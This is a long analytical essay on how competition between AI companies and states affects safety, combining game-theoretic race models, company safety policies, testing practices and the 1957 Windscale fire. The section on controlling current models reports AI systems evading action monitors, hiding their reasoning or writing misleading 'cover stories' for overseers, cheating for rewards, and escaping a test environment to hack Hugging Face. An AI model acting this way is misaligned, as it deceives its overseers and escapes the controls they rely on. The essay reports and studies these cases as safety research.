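In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's system add to the risk, the total rises, partly because the loser has usually taken fewer precautions and partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. Their version is closer to the AI industry, where several companies already deploy powerful models at once. A disaster in these models harms everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead considers developers who move faster by ignoring safety but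 may lose their own gains in a setback. If most accidents set back the developer who caused them, and happen early enough, developers have less to gain from ignoring safety.

Competition can also encourage waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments, although the advantage of being first can also make them deploy too early. A company might wait in this way with a new product, but a government probably would not if it expected the first ASI to make any later ones irrelevant.

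The models treat each state or company as a single player with one set of preferences, and most give it no way to make a binding promise. In practice, laws can bind companies, and states might reach an agreement if they could check each other's compliance. The models also assume that all players fear a disaster equally, except in an extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who assume that democracies fear one more than autocracies do. In that extension, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects its rival to cut corners. An American government that wrongly believed Chinese developers were careless could become more careless itself for the same reason.

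The 2013 model's most important omission may be uncertainty, since its teams know exactly how dangerous their own choices are. Real developers have to guess, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even those who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose five laboratories honestly estimate the risk of the same new system at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and each would build it only if its own estimate was below 4%. Four would hold back, but the first would build it, even if the true risk was 15%. None of these laboratories is reckless or hostile, and adding more of them would make it more likely that at least one badly underestimated the danger.

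## What competition has done to safety work so far

The models predict that rivals will skimp on safety, but nobody can observe how OpenAI would behave without competitors. The evidence about real developers is less direct, and comes from the rules companies write for themselves, the time they give their testers, what their employees tell reporters, and what the companies refuse to publish. Much of it fits the prediction, though in 2026 the leading companies also delayed model releases and paid for expensive safeguards.

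### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

Several leading AI companies have published policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

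As an exception, the policy lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Relaxing safeguards because a rival has released a less protected model is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If one company already sells a model that will help anybody attack a power grid, strict safeguards on a second model protect fewer people, because an attacker can use the first. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, since a second system that might escape its makers adds to the risk whatever the first developer did. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer also sets a low floor. If a rival's model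 refuses half of all dangerous requests, a company whose model refuses 95% could drop to 60% and still meet the requirement. The only other limit would be the company's own judgment about overall risk, and several companies could each conclude that their own contribution was small.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when OpenAI introduced it, but other companies have similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers do the same.

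Anthropic has widened its exception over time. Its first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if any competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 the company adopted a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In that policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused by themselves, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

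Anthropic changed what it had promised to do and gave competition as the reason. That goes further than writing such an exception, which a company may never use.

Written rules can also fall behind the models they cover. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the rules as a model called Astra neared that level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical.

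### Shorter tests and worried staff

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing new models from months to days, under pressure to keep its competitive edge. One person who had tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, said testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The company published its new Preparedness Framework shortly after such reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

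A computer may do in a day what took people a month, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing problems that took time to discover. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that companies have already begun the corner-cutting he warns about.

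More recent worries concern unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

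The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. They also described what executives might do rather than anything executives had done. The companies had not released the models in question, which is what a careful developer would do.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would protect the public from people who would misuse them, but it would not slow a race much. A company could still use its best model to build the next one, and fewer outsiders could examine it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

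### China as an argument against rules

Laws could relieve companies of some of this pressure by binding all of them at once. American officials have used the rivalry with China to argue against such laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and said American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

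Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's response in September 2026 to calls for a slowdown: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He has since softened a little, and Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On that view, how much regulation is acceptable depends on what China does, much as OpenAI's safeguards may depend on what the least careful developer does.

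But officials might have opposed regulation even without a rival, and competition may have given them a persuasive reason for a policy they already wanted. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) calls the China argument "a self-serving con". Hyams is a former chief executive of the job site Indeed and a board member of a group that campaigns for AI guardrails. He points out that the administration making this argument also reopened sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. The administration has also cut regulation in industries unrelated to superintelligence.

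The argument has not prevented all regulation either. OpenAI now publishes a separate document explaining how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### What Anthropic would not let METR publish

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a clear case of competition limiting what outsiders can learn. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people at the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI, and took no payment.

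The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

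METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other researchers might have helped if they had seen it.

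Anthropic may have wanted to protect its lead or to avoid speeding up a race it considers dangerous. A developer without rivals would have had neither reason for the restriction. The restriction is awkward because METR was studying how close AI is to an intelligence explosion, which governments and the public need to know when deciding whether to intervene.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A company could make such a judgment late even without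 competitors, but if crossing a threshold brings burdensome obligations, a close race gives it another reason to decide that it has not crossed yet.

### How well developers can control current models

How much a faster pace harms safety depends partly on how far researchers have got with the control problem, and one of their main methods is becoming less reliable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or another AI can check it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In one set of tests, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes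 (closed environments meant to contain them), and recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

More worryingly, Mills's sources said the companies' most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. They also said that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, makes models better at cheating to earn their rewards. Competition probably makes this harder to correct, because a company that gave up a powerful training method to keep its models easier to monitor could fall behind companies that kept using it.

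Containment has failed outside simulations too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A company in the middle of a race therefore used some AI labour for safety, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expected fierce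 competition to push that labour towards capabilities.

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, a faster race doesn't have to leave safety further behind. But these agents worked on failures that people had already identified and could measure. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them may have a failure that nobody knows to measure. Methods that work on small models may also fail on much larger ones, and finding out takes time even if there are plenty of ideas.

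### Delays that companies chose

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

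This suggests that competition does not always win out over safety, because a six-week delay puts a developer at a disadvantage. In November, METR found that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a rival that started level with Anthropic and kept going for six weeks while Anthropic stood still would end up with models that could handle tasks about 1.3 times as long.

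But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the training delay. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the delay and estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. The delay gives everyone else little extra time, but it could still improve safety by more than that figure suggests, because Anthropic can use it to protect the new model against theft and prepare better tests.

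OpenAI also paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that it now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a lot in an industry short of chips.

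Outside scrutiny has also spread from one company to another. METR finished its work inside Anthropic in late October. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei has argued that a leading company can get others to adopt good practices, and this may be an example, though the Hugging Face incident may also have given OpenAI a reason to accept scrutiny.

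OpenAI's new spending followed an embarrassing public failure. A company has commercial reasons to prevent another one, since customers and regulators will notice. It has less reason to prepare for failures that have never happened, which matter most with ASI. Anthropic's restraint is better evidence that a company will sometimes act before a failure. Besides the training delay, in April 2026 it withheld its Mythos Preview model, which was able to find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, counts this among the signs of the company's growing importance to national security.

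Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would do more for safety if their rivals did. Anthropic wrote in June that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that whoever continued while others paused "could inherit the lead". OpenAI also argues that a laboratory can lose ground by holding back alone. These statements are weak evidence by themselves, because blaming rivals is convenient for a company that would rather keep going. Delays that cost the companies money make the statements more believable, and those delays have been short, which is consistent with a fear of losing ground.

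### The fire at Windscale

No government is known to have run a crash programme to build ASI, so evidence about states has to come from other technologies. One useful case is the October 1957 fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, which Lorna Arnold describes in *Windscale 1957* (1992).

Britain had built two reactors there to make plutonium for its first atomic bombs. Fans blew air through their graphite cores to cool them. In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too, and it was soon in a hurry, because an international ban on nuclear tests seemed likely. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from January 1957, also hoped that a successful test would persuade the United States to resume the nuclear cooperation it had cut off in 1946.

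The bomb programme wanted tritium, a form of hydrogen that the reactors were not designed to make. To meet the new demands, operators ran the reactors harder and loaded them with cartridges of a lithium and magnesium alloy, which burns easily. Radiation also left energy stored in the graphite, and the operators had to release it periodically by gently heating the core. These releases interrupted production, and the operators had lengthened the interval between them.

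They began an overdue release in one reactor on 7 October. The next day they thought it was dying away and heated the core again. Their temperature gauges were not in the hottest parts, so they did not discover until 10 October that the fuel was on fire. Carbon dioxide failed to put it out. On 11 October they poured in water and shut off the air, and the fire went out. The authorities then banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland because of radioactive iodine.

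Filters on the chimneys kept the accident from being much worse. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on them late in construction, and people at the site called them "Cockcroft's Folly". Like most precautions against rare disasters, they looked like a waste of money until they were needed.

At Windscale, the British government used up a safety margin to meet a political deadline, though no enemy was about to overtake it. Britain was mostly competing for a place among the great powers while it still had the chance. If that was enough to make a government compromise safety, fear of a rival's decisive advantage could lead to much greater compromises. But the push for a hydrogen bomb was not the only cause of the fire. The gauges and the air cooling were part of the reactor's original design, and British engineers knew too little about energy stored in graphite. The official inquiry thought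 that the second heating had probably burst a uranium cartridge, while others have suspected the lithium and magnesium cartridges. A fire might eventually have broken out even in a reactor that made only plutonium.

### Races around a table

Simulation games let researchers watch people make choices that no government has yet faced. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and three colleagues, draws on 43 games of one such simulation, Intelligence Rising, over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies and decide what to develop as AI becomes more powerful.

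Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Companies' interests often clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, as one would expect if teams could steal technology they had failed to develop. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

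These findings come from the facilitators' experience, not from a controlled experiment comparing groups with and without rivals. The designers also chose the rules, including how much players must give up for safety and how likely a neglected system is to cause a disaster, so the games can't be used to estimate the real values. People who sign up for a game about AI risk may be more worried than the average minister, or more willing to gamble because nobody will die. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked than for estimating how often states would make them.

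### From companies to states

OpenAI and Anthropic's rivalry with each other has affected them more directly than any other. Their safety policies refer to other developers, whether American or Chinese, and a laboratory in the same city can take their customers and researchers sooner than one in Beijing. So the evidence about companies does not show that competition with China has already made American AI less safe, except perhaps through its effect on regulation.

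States would probably feel more pressure than companies in one respect. A company that comes second loses money and might fail, but a government may believe that coming second would end its independence. In the 2013 model's terms, enmity would be higher. There is also no authority that could impose the same safety rules on both states, whereas Congress already has the power to do so for American companies.

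In other respects a state might be more careful than a company. It does not need to launch a product this quarter, and it could pay for both safety and speed. A government would also have to answer for a disaster that killed its own citizens, while a company can lose no more than it is worth. The nuclear powers spent heavily on locks and procedures to prevent unauthorised launches, even while they competed to build more weapons.

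A government could hide its mistakes more easily, though. Outsiders know as much as they do about the two companies because employees talk to reporters, assessors publish their findings and some laws require disclosure. A secret national project could prevent all three. Macmillan withheld the full report on the Windscale fire, partly because he feared that publishing it would hurt the chance of American cooperation, and the public did not see it until 1988.

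## Would a state race even if its rival held back?

A government that cuts corners because a rival is close behind might stop if the rival stopped, or it might keep racing in order to win. The prospects for any agreement depend on which it would do. If each side would keep racing, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would have to deter cheating with penalties. In a trust dilemma, where each side would stop if the other did, a treaty would mainly have to give them confidence that the other would hold back. Researchers have modelled the choice in several ways and reached different answers, mostly because they assumed different things about what restraint would involve and what leaders fear most.

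### When accelerating pays

The simplest model comes from RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means moving resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will get AGI first. Four quantities describe their situation:

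- *A* is what the first country gains.
- *B* is what the other country gains once the technology spreads to it.
- *x* is the chance that a country which holds back to the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It is less than one half. If both make the same choice, their chances are equal.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, whether from misuse, war or a system that nobody controls.

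Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the extra 20 percentage points add 16, and the country expects 76 minus *c*. Its rival expects 44 minus *c*. If both accelerate, their chances are equal again and each expects 60 minus *c*.

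The table shows the results for a low and a high cost. The first number in each cell is a country's own payoff and the second is its rival's.

| | *c* = 10, rival holds back | *c* = 10, rival accelerates | *c* = 30, rival holds back | *c* = 30, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60, 60 | 34, 66 | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| Accelerate | 66, 34 | 50, 50 | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

When the cost is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer 60 each to 50 each, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country does best to copy its rival, which makes the game a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game"). The threshold is a cost of 16, which equals what a country gains by improving its odds. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a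 trust dilemma if it is smaller. The threshold would fall to 4 if accelerating barely improved a country's odds, with *x* at 0.45, and would rise to 32 with *x* at 0.1.

A trust dilemma can still end in a race. With a cost of 30, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 53% likely (16/30) to do the same. A higher cost lowers this threshold, to 10% at a cost of 160. But no cost is high enough to make a country hold back if its rival is certain to accelerate. The rival's acceleration already imposes the full cost on both countries, so accelerating too gains 16 and loses nothing. Tan uses the same reasoning when he argues that a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision. He points out that the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, while his own describes them during one. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that restraint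 is much easier to agree on early.

### Gains on the way to AGI

Governments can change their minds, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each of many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries collect returns from the AI they already have.

Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps to it. With a cost of 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than mutual restraint when AGI arrives. A country might still hold back if restraint brought higher returns in the rounds before that. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an average of nine rounds come before it, so restraint has to return only about 0.7 more per round to make up the difference. At a 50% chance, it has to return 6 more per round, and at 80%, 24 more.

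A country that accelerated might earn more than one that held back long before anyone had AGI, because customers usually prefer more capable models. That would give it another reason to race, although holding back might earn more if it let a country put its chips and engineers into useful products.

The possibility of retaliation does more to support restraint. Suppose both countries hold back, but each will accelerate permanently once it sees the other do so. A country that cheats then improves its odds for only one round and starts a race that will impose the full cost. If interim returns are the same at either pace, restraint is stable as long as *c* is greater than 16 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a cost of 10, restraint is stable if the chance is below 62.5%, even though the same numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma when the countries choose only once. Restraint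 is easier still to sustain if interim returns are higher when both countries hold back than when both race.

A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. A year's head start is unlikely to decide anything when AGI is far off, but a few weeks' lead might during an intelligence explosion. The RAND model keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, so it leaves out this growing temptation to cheat. Restraint also breaks down if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither has a reason to hold back in that round, so the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first.

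In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse, as does the prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

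### If restraint means that nobody builds

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma. They think a state that builds ASI risks war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home, and that these dangers are so great that each state would rather nobody had ASI than have it alone. A state would therefore hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, but two of its cells appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2, and the rival gets 0. Cooperating would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. This version fits their text:

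| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Build | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

Their numerical example requires much more trust. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds ASI and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, and it counts losing control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. This is still a trust dilemma, because if China were certain to abstain, the United States could avoid the 10% risk by abstaining too. But it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would abstain, and it is only 80% sure, so it builds. If the risks of war and tyranny raised the total risk of building to 23%, more than 77% confidence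 would be enough. Even among people who accept that the game is a trust dilemma, most of the practical disagreement about whether states could reach an agreement is over where the required confidence falls between 11% and 90%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out when a state would be tempted to build superintelligence alone. In its model, nothing changes if nobody builds. A state that builds alone either wins the race or loses control of the system, which dooms everyone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that trusts its rival not to build has no reason to build once the risk of losing control is above 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1%.

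This threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a state that is certain its rival won't build cannot lose. Only the attraction of winning could tempt it to build. In the RAND model, by contrast, AGI arrives even if both countries hold back, and a careful rival may still get it first, so each country has a reason to improve its odds. The same government could face a prisoner's dilemma if restraint means building carefully, and a trust dilemma if it means not building at all.

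The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that ASI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built one. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post replies that the threshold is as high as 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good. This is a good reply to Ash's figure, but his point about retaliation still matters, because a state that wrongly trusted its rival might never be able to correct the mistake.

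### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues do not assume either kind of dilemma. In their model, which game the states are playing depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, *C*, is how far a catastrophe falls below zero. It can be much greater than 1.
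- Technological uncertainty makes luck matter more and capability less.

Each state either pauses, taking full precautions, or races, which makes it faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. That figure is based partly on the views of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Median forecasts for human extinction alone are often around 5%. Roussel and colleagues call the pause a moratorium, but in their model someone still gets ASI if both states pause. In this respect the model is closer to RAND's than to Katzke and Futerman's.

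In this example, the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and uncertainty is low, at 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. The table shows a state's expected payoff for three values of *C*.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
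| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does best to race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one form of it. In the world they call Trust, at *C* = 5, each state does best to copy the other. In Safe Harmony, at *C* = 10, each does best to pause even if the other races.

The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead of the other. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to win. The next table shows how the boundaries between the worlds move as one assumption changes at a time. In this model, racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 is roughly what a laggard could make up by cutting corners.

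| | Both race | Trust | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, *W* = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Frontrunner ahead by 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
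| Frontrunner ahead by 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. So does more uncertainty, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race. If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, it can pause while the laggard races and still win 62% of the time. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it will race unless it thinks catastrophe would be several times worse than defeat. An American lead might therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less so. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of several months into this scale, so we can't tell from the model which row applies today.

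The boundaries also depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. In the first row, if racing gave the same speed at a risk of only 5%, the line between Preemption and Trust would rise from 1.6 to about 6.8. A government whose advisers considered the risk low could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one with the same values but a higher estimate of the risk was in a trust dilemma.

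Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in their model of two firms. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing no longer is. The firms in the model care only about profits, which a disaster would end. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier to sustain.

### Whether one racer is already enough

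In the RAND model, the full harm occurs once one country accelerates, and a second country adds none by accelerating too. If the second country added more than 16 units to the harm each country suffers, it would do better to hold back.

Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter. If two equal states both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If only one races, the risk is about 12%, because the careful state sometimes wins. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore gains only a three-percentage-point reduction in risk, so the gap between defeat and catastrophe must be almost nine times the gap between victory and defeat before pausing is worthwhile. Without that reduction, Safe Harmony between equal states would be impossible.

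If a second project adds more risk, the choice can become a prisoner's dilemma. It does in an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where the chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither state advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Each state values survival at 1 and strategic control of the world at 4, and gets half of that control if they compete on equal terms. The example also subtracts development costs.

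If the value of survival rises from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes, each state would still prefer to advance while its rival pauses, but it would rather pause than double the danger if its rival is advancing. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the stable outcomes, one state races and the other holds back, so each would try to convince the other that it will never stop. At a survival value of 10, each state pauses whatever the other does. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values his example puts on survival and control, yet these values determine which of the three games the states are playing.

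The effect of one state holding back may also depend on which state it is. In Gan's simulation of a leader and a follower six months behind, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for a year, close to the 27% if both pause. The follower needs about that whole year to catch up, and the leader spends it on safety research. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the first state to finish ends the danger from the other. But they suggest that a leader might make everyone considerably safer by pausing alone for a limited time, whereas a follower that paused alone would do little to reduce the danger from the most capable system.

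### Subordination or catastrophe

The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. A government that shared this view would hold back even if it had very little trust in its rival. Katzke and Futerman expect governments to be more selfish. They quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that a threat to humanity is a threat to every nation, since no state can outlive the human race. They agree, but argue that a state may still run a small risk of extinction to avoid a larger risk of conquest.

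Whether a government that sees conquest as just as bad as extinction would race depends on the model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with *W* at 1, its *C* would be zero, and two equal states with that view would both race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States has this view and is still in a trust dilemma, though it has to be 90% sure that China will hold back. The results differ because holding back in Katzke and Futerman's example means that nobody builds ASI, so nobody is conquered, while in Roussel and colleagues' model it means that both states build ASI carefully and one of them still loses.

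If restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, the fear of subordination mainly affects how sure a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −20, and building carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, whether one state builds or both do. A state that builds alone comes first, and if both build, each is equally likely to come first. If defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is more than 45% sure that its rival will. That threshold rises to 71% if defeat is worth −5, and to 89% if defeat is worth −19, almost as bad as catastrophe.

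Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving catastrophe out of what states care about. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a state that pauses alone always loses, however dangerous its systems are. This may fairly describe how some defence ministries think, but it assumes, without showing, that they would give catastrophe no weight when deciding whether to race.

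Even leaders who fear catastrophe might race if they trusted their own engineers more than their rival's. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". If a leader counts catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and thinks the risk is 10% if their own project finishes first and 20% if the rival's does, the premium is 100. It grows with the leader's fear of catastrophe. Two governments could both reason this way, each believing itself the more careful, and at least one would be wrong. But the premium exists only if the rival would otherwise build superintelligence, so it gives no reason to race against a state that has credibly stopped.

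### What leaders would have to believe

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see uncontrolled ASI as more harmful. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. In a poll the same year, 61% of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of advanced AI, and several set up safety institutes. This evidence shows that many people consider a catastrophe possible, but not that leaders consider one much worse than losing to a rival. Most of it also comes from before the Trump administration made winning the race its official aim.

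It would be more useful to know how leaders rank having ASI alone against nobody having it, a comparison missing from Nicholson's railway memorandum. Records of private discussions about AI, such as instructions to negotiators or minutes of security councils, would be better evidence than speeches, because a government that intends to race loses nothing by saying it would stop if others did. Amodei's support for a verifiable global freeze that includes China suggests the preferences of a trust dilemma, while Trump's talk of winning suggests that he wants ASI whatever China does, though neither man has had to choose.

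Leaders' personal hopes could matter too. One reader of the LessWrong post points out that building ASI quickly might let a powerful individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Someone who believed this would value winning far more than they would on national interest alone.

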